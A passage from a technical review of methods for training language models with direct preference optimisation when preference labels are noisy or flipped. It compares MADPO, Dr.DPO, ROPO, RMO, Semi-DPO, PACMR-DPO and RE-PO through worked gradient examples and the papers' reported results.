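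T is the threshold between hard and easy pairs. The coefficient c depends on the size of the gap h, and is above 1 for gaps smaller than T and below 1 for larger ones. The push is w(h)σ(−m), so the loss has no target margin, but the weights change the margin at which training settles. If the labels on a close pair favour one response at the rate σ(h), the weights turn that rate into σ(c·h), and the model learns a margin of c·h instead of h. With c = 4, a gap of 0.4 (a 60% preference) becomes a margin of 1.6 (83%).

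The weight also depends on whether the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. With c = 4, the weight is 1.42 if the chosen response scores 0.5 higher, 0.32 if it scores 0.5 lower, and less than 0.01 if it scores 2 lower. MADPO therefore strengthens a close pair when the reward model agrees with its label and weakens it otherwise. If the reward model is right, this protects against a pair like C much more strongly than γ-PO does.

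When the reward model contradicts a label by more than T, the protection disappears and the pair gets a weight of 1, as in DPO. Rho includes this cap because the formula would otherwise give these most suspicious labels enormous weights. The cap also undoes most of the weakening of easy pairs. Rho states that the learned margin is c·h for every pair, but the proof covers only pairs below the threshold. For pairs above the threshold, the rare labels that favor the worse response keep their full weight, and the learned margin can fall below h by at most about 0.7. With h = 8 and c = 0.5, the learned margin is 7.98, while c·h is 4.

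Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with 97,712 human-labelled pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. In net win rate (wins minus losses), MADPO beat DPO by 31 to 35 points, depending on the sampling temperature, and β-DPO by 2 to 11. Against the untrained model, a version that only strengthened hard pairs scored 80 to 83, a version that only weakened easy pairs scored 48 to 52, and DPO scored 42 to 45. Weakening easy pairs had a small effect, as the formula predicts.

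These gains are large, but they do not show that near-ties are valuable. In the sensitivity tests T was usually 7, and a gap of 7 means that the reward model assigns a 99.9% probability to one response being better. Nearly any pair short of certainty therefore counts as hard, so strengthening hard pairs resembles lowering β for most of the dataset. Rho also flipped the labels of easy pairs amounting to 30% of the training set, but measured only gradient size, not the quality of the trained model. Rho states that its results come from one model family and one task.

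γ-PO uses the margin of the model being trained, while MADPO uses the gap from a separate reward model. If pair C, with m = −2, had a reward gap of +8, γ-PO would treat it as doubtful and reduce its target, while MADPO would treat it as easy and leave it at nearly full weight.

When the two measures agree that a pair is close, the better treatment depends on why it is close. Random flips shrink a reward model's gaps. With 20% flips, as the previous section showed, a 90% preference appears as a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20, so doubling the margin roughly restores it. Strengthening is also reasonable when the difference is real but subtle, such as one wrong digit in a long calculation, and the labels are mostly correct. Weakening is safer for ties, because the true gap is zero and multiplying the estimated gap turns an error of 0.3 into one of 1.2. Relabelling a sample of close pairs would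 show how many have a consistent answer, but neither paper reports doing this.

### Dividing by the uncertainty of the prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep target margins but add a separate quantity for noise. Their margins come from annotators, who record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. The noise enters as a scale q for each prompt. A larger q means that the same difference in reward gives a less predictable choice. In one version of the method, the loss divides the whole difference between the implicit margin and its target by the scale:

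L = −log σ( (m − γ)/q ), so push = (1/q) σ( (γ − m)/q )

The factor 1/q can lower C's push proportionally more than A's, which a target margin alone cannot do. With γ = 0.5, raising q from 1 to 2 lowers C's push from 0.92 to 0.39, but A's only from 0.18 to 0.16. A second version divides m by q and then subtracts γ, so a noisier prompt also needs a larger implicit margin to reach its target.

Estimating q is the difficult part. Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each model then supplies margins for the group it was not trained on. A small network learns to predict q from features of the prompt. Its fitting loss pushes the scale up where the auxiliary margins fall short of their targets. A penalty keeps the scales near 1, and they are restricted to between 0.5 and 2. The final model trains with these scales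 frozen.

A prompt's scale, q, cannot be determined from a single pair. If the target margin is 1, a reward difference of 2 with q = 1 gives (2 − 1)/1 = 1, and a difference of 3 with q = 2 gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the loss is the same. Khorasani and colleagues prove that several comparisons on the same prompt can determine q, but only if their target margins cannot all be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. Most prompts in their data have just one distinct pair of responses, so the network depends on similarities between prompts. They caution that its output may reflect task difficulty or errors of the auxiliary models as well as annotation noise. Each prompt also has only one q, so q is the same for correct and flipped labels on that prompt.

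Their strongest version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat a matched DPO model in 68% of comparisons on 400 test prompts and 65% on 800, with a reward model as judge. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. This version combines strength margins, prompt scales and length normalisation, so these results do not show how much the scales contribute.

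### Selecting pairs by score gap

A simpler way to use the score gap is to drop pairs with close scores before training. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, measured how much data this removes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in three rounds, each with new answers from the current model. GPT-4o rated those answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. They varied the minimum score gap required for two answers to form a pair.

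| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Mean rating of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The strictest rule kept 1.2% of the pairs, and the win rate hardly changed. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between rows may be noise. GPT-4o was also the judge. The close pairs seem to have contributed little here, but the nearly flat scores aren't evidence that they did harm. The study has no unfiltered run for comparison.

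By Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate, training with 40% of labels flipped requires about 25 times as many pairs as training with clean labels. Even at that noise rate, the 147,000 pairs that the strictest rule in the table discards would be worth about 5,900 clean ones, over three times the number it keeps. Discarding them made no visible difference, which suggests that the number of pairs did not limit this model, or that the pairs overlapped heavily because each prompt could supply many of them. With one pair per prompt, the same rule would also remove most of the prompts.

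In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct comparison on image generators. They generated four images for each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on all six pairs, only the pair with the largest score gap, or only the pair with the smallest. Training on the largest-gap pairs gave the fastest learning and the best final result, training on the smallest-gap pairs gave the worst, and training on all six fell in between. The two single-pair conditions used the same number of pairs, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between them.

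Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result to small gaps that fall within the noise of human judgement. But the reward model that measured the gaps also chose the winners, so no label was flipped relative to its scores. Training on the smallest-gap pairs may have helped little because the two images were about equally good.

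## Weights from estimated trustworthiness

A target margin barely reduces the push of a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts. Multiplying the pair's loss by a small number reduces it directly. A reliability weight w is a number between 0 and 1 that does this, so the push becomes

push = w σ(−m)

A weight of 0.1 lowers C's push from 0.88 to 0.09, and a weight of 0 removes the pair from training. No weight makes the push negative, so a weight can remove the effect of a flipped label but cannot train the model in the opposite direction. The posteriors in the next section can do both.

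Across many similar pairs, weights can do more. Suppose a share q of the labels favours the first response, and those labels get weight w₁ while the others get w₂. Qu and colleagues show that the model then learns the margin

m = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( w₁ / w₂ )

In the earlier example of a 90% preference with 20% flips, giving the labels that favor the first response 3.2 times the weight of the others restores the correct margin. Weights can even correct for the length-biased judge in the other example, where the labels that favor the short answer need 2.1 times the weight of the others.

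Calculating these ratios requires the true rate of preference, which the developer does not know. The methods below replace it with the model's own loss, other raters' judgements, or a second optimisation.

### Dr.DPO and the model's own loss

Distributionally robust optimisation normally prepares a model for the worst case. It considers every way of reweighting the data within some distance of the original, finds the one with the highest average loss, and trains on that. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, build their method, Dr.DPO, on this idea. But the objective they write down looks for the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, which is the one with the lowest loss. With KL divergence as the distance, it gives

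L = −β′ log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

The constant β′ is separate from DPO's β. Differentiating with respect to one pair's margin gives the DPO push multiplied by

w = σ(m)^(1/β′) / average of σ(m)^(1/β′)

The weight rises with the probability the model gives the label. A small β′ concentrates training on pairs the model already orders as labelled, and a large β′ brings the method close to plain DPO. In the table, A, B and C make up the whole batch. The last column reverses the sign of the exponent, as a search for the worst case would require.

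| Pair | DPO push | Weight, β′ = 1 | Push, β′ = 1 | Push, β′ = 0.5 | Push, β′ = 2 | Push in the true worst case, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 1.76 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.92 |

The weights average 1, so A's weight is above 1. Dividing them all by the largest would scale them to the range 0 to 1 and change only the size of the training step.

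At the default β′ of 1, C pushes no harder than A. True worst-case training would more than double C's push, which a developer would not want if C's label is flipped. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call their weights a worst-case distribution. In their example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and weights of about 2 and 0 raise the total from −1.1 to −0.2, which is the best case.

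The same confusion of signs affects the paper's guarantee. According to the theorem, the Dr.DPO loss plus an error term is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly ranked dataset. But the proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which is a lower bound on the loss because the loss is the negative log-likelihood. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on the ideal data. The method may still work, because favouring low-loss pairs protects against flipped labels when the model is mostly right.

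Dr.DPO also exaggerates preferences. At β′ = 1, the ratio w₁/w₂ is σ(m)/σ(−m), whose logarithm is m. The formula for the learned margin becomes m = log(q/(1 − q)) + m, which has no solution unless the labels split evenly. The model therefore keeps moving towards certainty even if only 60% of people prefer a response, although the updates shrink as the margin grows. At β′ = 2, the margin settles at twice the DPO value. For the 90% preference with 20% flips, that gives 2.09, close to the correct 2.20. With clean labels it gives 4.39, equivalent to a 99% preference.

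Wu and colleagues tested Dr.DPO by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The table shows how often each trained model's implicit rewards ranked test pairs in the same order as the original labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
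| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr.DPO is ahead at every noise rate, but most of its lead over DPO is already present on the original data, where it leads by 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 points when 40% of the labels are flipped. Wu and colleagues conclude that the original dataset must contain wrong labels, which is plausible but not the only possible explanation.

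With GPT-4 as the judge, Dr.DPO beat the dataset's chosen responses in 56.7% of comparisons when trained on the original labels, and in 61.7% when trained with 40% of them flipped. Extra wrong labels should not improve a model, so differences of five points in this test may be due to chance, and the paper gives no error estimates.

### ROPO and noise-tolerant losses

ROPO also uses the model's own uncertainty. According to Qu and colleagues, it suppresses the gradients of highly uncertain pairs and alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering.

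A loss is noise-tolerant if random flips don't move its minimum. The simplest example is σ(−m), the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label. The losses for the two directions always add up to 1. With a share ε of the labels flipped, the average loss is therefore

(1 − ε) σ(−m) + ε (1 − σ(−m)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(−m)

Flipped labels make the slope shallower, but for any ε below 0.5 the loss still falls as m rises in the true direction. Unlike the debiased loss, this one needs no estimate of ε. The push is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.10 for A and C and 0.25 for B. This is the DPO push multiplied by σ(m), so it matches Dr.DPO at β′ = 1, except that Dr.DPO also divides by the average weight.

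Combining such a loss with filtering makes sense because noise-tolerant training discourages the model from fitting the flipped labels, so those pairs keep a high loss and are easier to find. Removing them gives the next round cleaner data. Cho and colleagues, who reran ROPO and Dr.DPO alongside their own method, object that filtering wastes the flipped pairs, which would be useful with their labels reversed.

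### Hard pairs and wrong pairs

These methods treat a high loss as evidence of a bad label, but a high loss can also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose one response to a physics question is short and correct, and the other is fluent and contains a subtle error. The annotator chooses the short one, but the model scores the fluent one higher, with a margin of −2. On another pair the annotator clicks the wrong button, and the margin is again −2. Both pairs have a loss of 2.13, so any weight that depends only on the loss is the same for both.

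When a model contradicts a label, whether the label or the model is more likely to be wrong depends on how accurate the model is and how noisy the labels are. Suppose 10% of the labels in 1,000 pairs are flipped, regardless of difficulty, and the model orders 65% of the pairs correctly. It then contradicts 315 correct labels and 65 flipped ones, so a method that ignores these pairs loses a correct label about five times out of six. If the model is right 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped, it contradicts 80 correct labels and 180 flipped ones, and ignoring those pairs removes mostly errors.

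The first case resembles the dialogue experiment by Wu and colleagues, where DPO's test accuracy on the original data was 64%. If the test labels also contain errors, the model's true accuracy was higher. Even allowing for that, a weight based on loss probably suppressed many correct labels, but accuracy still improved.

Selective DPO (2025) reports that overly difficult examples harm training even when their labels are correct. If so, giving a hard pair less weight can help even if its label is correct. In that case, a gain from loss-based weights is not evidence that the weights found wrong labels, and Dr.DPO's lead on unaltered data does not show that the data contained flipped labels. The weights may reflect which pairs the model can currently learn from rather than how reliable the labels are.

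This finding does not directly contradict Rho's success with strengthening hard pairs, because Rho's hard pairs are those with a small score gap, whereas in most of the methods here a pair is hard when the model in training ranks its two responses in the opposite order to the label. A pair with a small score gap may have a margin near zero, like B, and Dr.DPO at β′ = 1 leaves B with the largest push of the three.

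The right treatment of confident pairs may also differ from one dataset to the next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, trained image generators with Poly-DPO, which adds α σ(−m) to the DPO loss. The added term is the noise-tolerant loss from above, and the push becomes

push = σ(−m) (1 + α σ(m))

With α = 1, the pushes of A, B and C are 0.22, 0.75 and 0.99. The ratio of C's push to A's falls from about seven to about four. With α = −0.5, the ratio rises to about twelve. A positive α raises every push under Li and colleagues' formula, and raises C's by the smallest proportion, although they describe it as reducing the weight of extreme pairs.

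The recommended α for Poly-DPO is positive for Pick-a-Pic V2, a public dataset of image preferences with many conflicting labels, and negative for a synthetic dataset of very easy comparisons. On the paper's own carefully built dataset, the best α was close to zero, the value at which Poly-DPO is the same as plain DPO. After training on Pick-a-Pic V2, Poly-DPO beat DPO on GenEval by 6.9 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.3 points with the larger SDXL. GenEval checks whether an image contains the objects, colours and positions in the prompt. A developer can tune α to a dataset as a whole, but a single α cannot separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones within it.

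### Watching how the margin moves

Whether a margin rises or falls during training gives some extra evidence of a pair's trustworthiness. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026), short for Reward Margin Optimization, uses this to discard pairs before the main training run. It trains a proxy model on the full dataset and removes each pair whose margin was negative before this training and more negative after it.

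Training on a pair raises its margin if nothing else interferes. If the margin falls instead, other pairs must have outweighed its label. A hard pair that the proxy model is slowly learning has a rising margin, so it stays in the dataset even if the margin is still negative. A loss-based weight would suppress the pair.

The test can still remove correct labels. If most labels favour long answers, the margin of a pair that correctly favours a short one may fall as the model learns the general pattern. The filter also cannot use DPO's implicit margin as the starting margin, because it is zero for every pair at the start of training. At a later stage of the method, Ru and colleagues use the plain difference in log-probability, without a reference policy. If they also use this difference in the filter, it penalises longer responses, which usually have a lower total probability because they contain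 more tokens. Many pairs with a long chosen response would then start with a negative margin regardless of quality.

The method next thins out the pairs whose margins remain small in size. It keeps a pair with proxy margin δ with probability

0.5 [ 1 − tanh( (|δ| − τ) / γ ) ]

Here τ is a threshold and γ sets how gradual the cutoff is. As printed, the formula gives a high probability when |δ| is below τ and a probability close to zero when |δ| is far above τ, so it keeps the ambiguous pairs and discards the clear ones, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Changing the minus sign before tanh to a plus would fix this, and the released code should show which version produced the results.

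Ru and colleagues report average gains of 3.4% in length-controlled win rate and 5.2% in raw win rate, on models with one to three billion parameters. The full method also mixes large and small margins within each batch and adds a loss term that widens margins, so these gains do not measure the effect of the filter alone.

Discarding a pair prevents the model from memorising it later in the run, but the removal is permanent. Under Dr.DPO, a suppressed pair regains its weight if the model learns its ordering from other pairs. This is unlikely when no other pair contains the same information, because the suppressed pair's own gradient is too small to change the model much.

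### Splitting the data by consensus

Other raters can provide evidence that the model's loss does not contain. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to divide a dataset into trusted and doubtful pairs. The paper covers only image generators and focuses on pairs in which each image is better in some respects. One image may match the prompt and have a good composition, while the other has finer texture. The annotator must pick one, and if they pick the first, training favours everything about it, including its poorer texture.

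Liu and colleagues started with 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic V2, after removing ties, and ran five automatic scorers on them. Some predict human preferences, while others rate aesthetics or how well an image matches the prompt. At this stage, a pair is trusted and gets a weight of 1 if all five scorers agree with the human label, and otherwise it gets a weight of 0. This left 176,999 trusted pairs, or 21% of the data.

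Semi-DPO first trains a diffusion model on the trusted pairs, then uses it to label the rest. The model generates an image by removing noise over many steps, with early steps settling the composition and later ones the detail. Its implicit margin can therefore be computed separately at each step, where its sign selects the winner and its size measures confidence. Semi-DPO keeps only the labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold, which varies across steps because the model's accuracy does too. It then retrains the model on these labels together with the trusted pairs, and repeats the process.

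One image can therefore be preferred at the early steps and the other at the late ones. These new labels can also contradict the human label. Semi-DPO goes beyond reliability weighting because it can reverse a label as well as remove its influence.

Semi-DPO's benefit depends on the generator and is doubtful for the larger model, SDXL. On GenEval, Semi-DPO scored 47.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 43.0 for DPO, but with SDXL the scores were 58.4 and 58.0. On T2I-CompBench++, SDXL trained with Semi-DPO scored lower than SDXL trained with DPO in four of seven categories, including colour, shape and texture.

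Ablations measured by reward scores support both stages. Enlarging the group of scorers from two to five raised the average ImageReward score from 0.42 to 0.56. In a separate test, two rounds of relabelling raised it from 0.57 to 0.82. ImageReward is one of the five scorers that pick the trusted set, so some improvement on it is expected, but scores from MPS, which is outside the group, also rose in both tests.

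A human label can be right even when the scorers disagree about the pair. Liu and colleagues prove that pairs whose winner is worse on some quality make the training updates for that quality vary more, and they treat such labels as noise. But someone who prefers a well-composed image despite its weaker texture has made a real choice between the two qualities. The trusted set leaves out many such choices and keeps the pairs where one image is better by every measure. Those pairs are also likely to be easy, so hard pairs and mislabeled pairs again end up together in the doubtful group.

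### Learning the weights

A developer can learn the weights through a second optimisation instead of choosing a rule in advance. The usual version needs a small validation set with verified labels. An inner step trains the language model on the weighted pairs, and an outer step adjusts the weights to improve the model's results on the validation set. PACMR-DPO, a method from Qu and colleagues, replaces the validation set with a consistency test.

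For each pair, a small network takes the implicit margin m and the sum of the two implicit rewards, which reflects how good the responses are overall, and outputs two numbers, a and b. The pair's weight is σ(a·m + b). The method makes a trial update of the language model with these weights, then tests the updated model on a sample of training pairs. It rewords the prompts in this sample by translating them from English to Chinese and back, but leaves the responses unchanged. If the model is at least 60% confident in an ordering under the original prompt, it should give the same ordering under the reworded one. The outer loss measures how far the model falls short of this, and does not use the recorded labels.

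The network then raises the weight of pairs whose gradient updates also reduce the outer loss. Calculating this exactly for a large model would take a lot of computation, so Qu and colleagues approximate it by shifting the trainable parameters slightly in each direction along the outer gradient and measuring how each pair's loss changes. They also use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

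A consistent model may still be wrong. If it has learned to prefer padded answers, it will prefer them under both wordings of the prompt. The outer loss also falls when the model becomes more confident in orderings it already has. Consistency can therefore help against random flips, which leave most labels correct, but gives little protection against systematic bias.

Qu and colleagues tested the method only with randomly flipped labels, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. They trained Llama-2-7B and used GPT-5.1 to compare its answers on 800 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the same data. Their score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means no difference from DPO. The fifth column is calculated from their mean weights.

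| Task | Labels flipped | Mean weight, correct pairs | Mean weight, flipped pairs | Flipped pairs' share of total weight | Score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% | 1.48 |
| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% | 1.53 |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% | 1.50 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% | 1.45 |
| Dialogue | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% | 1.61 |
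| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% | 1.24 |

On summaries with 20% flips, the weights halve the flipped pairs' share of the total weight. But the gains over DPO do not follow how well the weights separate flipped pairs from the rest. The best score comes from dialogue with 30% flips, where the flipped pairs' share falls only from 30% to 24%. With 40% flips in dialogue, the weights barely separate the two groups, and the model still beats DPO. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than finding flipped labels. Weights that rise with the margin, like Dr.DPO's, also enlarge the margins that the model learns, which offsets the shrinkage from random flips.

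Comparisons with simpler weights help separate these effects. The table gives win rates against DPO. A rate below 50% can still be an improvement over DPO, because the judge may call a tie.

| Task | Labels flipped | Dr.DPO | Fixed weight σ(m) | PACMR-DPO | Weights learned from clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 55.4% | 55.0% | 61.6% | 52.8% |
| Summaries | 30% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
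| Summaries | 40% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Dialogue | 30% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| Dialogue | 40% | 39.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 39.0% |

The win rates of Dr.DPO and the fixed weight differ by at most 3.3 points. A small difference is expected if the Dr.DPO baseline used the default β′ of 1, because the two formulas then differ only by the batch average. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. PACMR-DPO is well ahead of both methods in three rows, modestly ahead in dialogue with 20% flips, and level with them in the other two.

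Part of this lead may depend on tuning. With a confidence threshold of 60%, Qu and colleagues got a win rate of 61.6% on summaries with 20% flips. The win rate was 54.6% at a threshold of 55% and 50.9% at 70%, both below Dr.DPO's 55.4%.

The last column shows results for the same weighting network trained on verified labels. PACMR-DPO has the higher win rate in four of the six rows, even though verified labels should be a better guide than consistency. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the whole range of preferences. Another possibility is that the form of the weights, which both versions share, matters more than the signal used to train them.

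The mean weights also don't show whether the network can separate hard pairs from mislabeled ones, because the comparison is between flipped pairs and all correct pairs, most of which may be easier. The network can distinguish two pairs with the same margin only through its second input, the sum of the rewards. Comparing the weights of flipped and correct pairs at equal margins would test whether that input helps.

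## Posteriors over which response is better: expectation-maximisation

A small reliability weight keeps a flipped pair from harming the model, but it also discards what the model could learn from the pair with its label reversed. Expectation-maximisation (EM) instead estimates the posterior w, the probability that the recorded label is correct, and trains the model on the recorded direction with weight w and on the opposite direction with weight 1 − w. In RE-PO (Cao et al., ICLR 2026), the combined update never trains the model towards the opposite of the recorded label while the label's source is right more often than wrong, even when w is near zero and the opposite direction has most of the weight.

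### Judging observers without an answer key

The idea comes from work on medical records by Dawid and Skene (1979). Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimates how often each observer makes mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true response. Counting an observer's errors requires the true responses, but working out which of several conflicting answers is probably true requires the error rates. EM, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", therefore starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. The expectation step (E-step) computes the probability of each possible true response, and the maximisation step (M-step) uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

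*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) applies the same reasoning to comparisons. Its method, Crowd-BT, gives each object a Bradley-Terry score and each annotator a reliability η, the probability that the annotator's choice matches the true preference. An annotator who clicks at random has η = 0.5, and those choices have no effect on the scores. An annotator who has misread the instructions and nearly always picks the wrong object has η near 0, so each choice counts as evidence for the opposite order. Crowd-BT alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities, using direct optimisation rather than EM, but it uses the same likelihood as RE-PO.

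Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents, which 624 annotators compared by reading difficulty. It ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Each document appeared in about 52 comparisons, so there was plenty of evidence for checking each annotator's labels. Preference datasets for language models, however, often contain only one label per pair. RE-PO checks each label against the language model itself, which may have learned the right ordering from similar pairs.

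### The posterior in RE-PO

RE-PO assumes that every pair has a true direction. A hidden variable z is 1 if the recorded label matches that direction and 0 if the label is flipped. For a source with reliability η, z is 1 with probability η.

The model in training gives the recorded direction a probability of σ(m). There are two ways to end up with the recorded label. Either the recorded direction is true and the annotator reports it correctly, or the opposite direction is true and the annotator gets it wrong. Adding the two cases gives

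P(recorded label) = η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)

The posterior is the share of this probability that comes from the first case:

w = η σ(m) / [ η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m) ]

This is easier to read as odds. Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, dividing w by 1 − w gives

w / (1 − w) = e^m × η / (1 − η)

The posterior odds that a label is correct are the model's odds multiplied by the source's odds. With η = 0.9, the source's odds are 9 to 1 in favour of any label. For pair C, whose margin is −2, the model's odds are about 7.4 to 1 against the label. The posterior odds are therefore about 1.2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.55.

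The annotator's reliability can change the posterior a great deal. Suppose two annotators have reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.81, and each has labelled a pair with a margin of −2. The posterior probability that the label is correct is 0.93 for the first annotator and 0.37 for the second. Weights that depend only on the loss, like those in Dr.DPO, would be the same for both labels.

### Training on both directions

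In the M-step, RE-PO holds w fixed and minimises the loss for both directions:

L = −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m)

The first term pulls the margin up with strength w σ(−m), and the second pulls it down with strength (1 − w) σ(m). The difference simplifies to

push = w − σ(m)

The model's probability for the label moves towards the posterior. The table adds a fourth pair, D, whose label the model contradicts more strongly than C's.

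| Pair | Margin m | Model's probability, σ(m) | Posterior w, η = 0.9 | Push, DPO | Push, conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | Push, RE-PO, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | −2 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| D | −4 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

At a margin of zero, w equals η, so RE-PO begins as label smoothing. The two methods diverge as the margins move away from zero. Label smoothing keeps a target of 0.9 for every pair, so it nearly stops training on A while still training strongly on D. RE-PO's target changes with the model's margin on each pair, so A keeps most of its DPO gradient, while D loses about seven eighths of its own.

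DPO's push grows as the margin falls. With η = 0.9, RE-PO's push peaks at 0.50, at a margin of about −1.1, and weakens as the margin falls further. This limits the damage from a flipped pair once the model has learned the right ordering, but it also slows learning from a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks badly wrong. RE-PO treats each label as either correct or flipped, with no state for a tie, so if pair B is a tie, its push of 0.40 is too strong.

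### Why the push never changes sign

If η is above one half, η/(1 − η) is above 1, so the posterior odds are always higher than the model's own odds. The push w − σ(m) is therefore always positive. Even when RE-PO gives a label a weight near zero, the pair still moves the model towards the recorded preference.

The second term can have most of the weight without reversing the direction of training. In pair D, its weight is 0.86 and the first term's is 0.14. But the model already gives the opposite direction a probability of 98%, so the second loss is almost flat and pulls the margin down with a strength of only 0.015. The first loss is steep, so it pulls the margin up with a strength of 0.139 despite its smaller weight. The net push is 0.12 towards the label. Cao and colleagues write that for a noisy label w approaches 0, and that the second term then "flips the optimization direction toward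 the true preference", but pair D shows that this doesn't follow.

An example from the RE-PO paper shows the same thing. A prompt asks for the topic of a text about a South Korean film, to be given only as a number. The chosen response gives the right number, then adds invented problems and answers, some of them wrong. The rejected response gives the number and a short explanation. The recorded label looks like a mistake, and RE-PO gives it a posterior w of about 0.037. Since RE-PO's push is w minus a positive number, it must be below 0.037, whereas DPO's would be above 0.96. RE-PO therefore almost ignores the pair, though its small remaining push still favours the rambling answer.

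If the trained model still prefers the short answer, it must have learned this preference from other pairs. In the earlier example of 90 correct pairs like A and ten flipped pairs like C, RE-PO with η = 0.9 has a net push towards the truth of 90 × 0.104 − 10 × 0.430, or 5.1, compared with 1.9 for plain DPO and 11.9 for the debiased loss. As the correct pairs raise the shared margin from 2 to 4, each flipped pair's push falls from 0.43 to 0.12.

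If a flipped pair has no similar pairs around it, nothing stops the model from learning the wrong label. For a fixed w, the loss is lowest where the model's odds equal the posterior odds. That point is the old margin plus log(η/(1 − η)), which adds 2.2 when η = 0.9. If the model could fit pair D separately, three complete M-steps would take its margin from −4 to −1.8, then 0.4, then 2.6, and the model would have memorised the error. RE-PO makes this slower than DPO does, because its gradient is small when the margin is very negative, but it does not prevent it.

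The rule about signs has one exception. In textbook EM, an M-step may consist of many updates with the same posteriors. If training on other pairs raises a pair's margin by more than 2.2 during these updates, the pair's outdated posterior pulls the margin back down. RE-PO's practical version avoids this by recomputing w for every batch.

### The same gradient without any posteriors

The update has a simpler description. Take the probability of the recorded label from the start of the derivation and use its negative logarithm as the loss:

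L = −log[ η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m) ]

This is the marginal likelihood, so called because it sums over the two possible values of z. Its derivative with respect to m is

−(2η − 1) σ(m) σ(−m) / [ η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m) ]

Substituting the formula for w shows that this equals −(w − σ(m)), as in RE-PO. Training with one gradient step per batch on this one-line loss therefore gives the language model the same gradient as RE-PO, without computing any posteriors. The posteriors are still useful for updating η and finding suspicious pairs.

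*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives the same gradient for a related method. The factor 2η − 1 determines the direction of the push, because everything else in the expression is positive. The push is zero at η = 0.5 and reverses only when η is below that.

Label smoothing approximates this loss. Like the debiased loss, the exact loss with η = 0.8 recovers the correct margin in the earlier example of a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped.

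If the developer overestimates the noise by setting η to 0.7 in that example, both losses drive the margin upwards without limit. Each pair's gradient with respect to the margin shrinks towards zero under the marginal likelihood, but not under the debiased loss. The marginal likelihood also limits each pair's loss, which stays between 0.11 and 2.30 when η = 0.9, whereas the DPO loss grows without limit as the model disagrees more strongly with a pair's label.

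### Learning the reliability

So far η has been a given number, but RE-PO estimates it along with the model. The M-step solution for η, the new reliability of a source, is the average posterior of all that source's labels.

Computing this average over a whole dataset after every model update would be slow, so the practical version uses the current batch:

η ← (1 − α) η + α × (average w of the source's labels in the batch)

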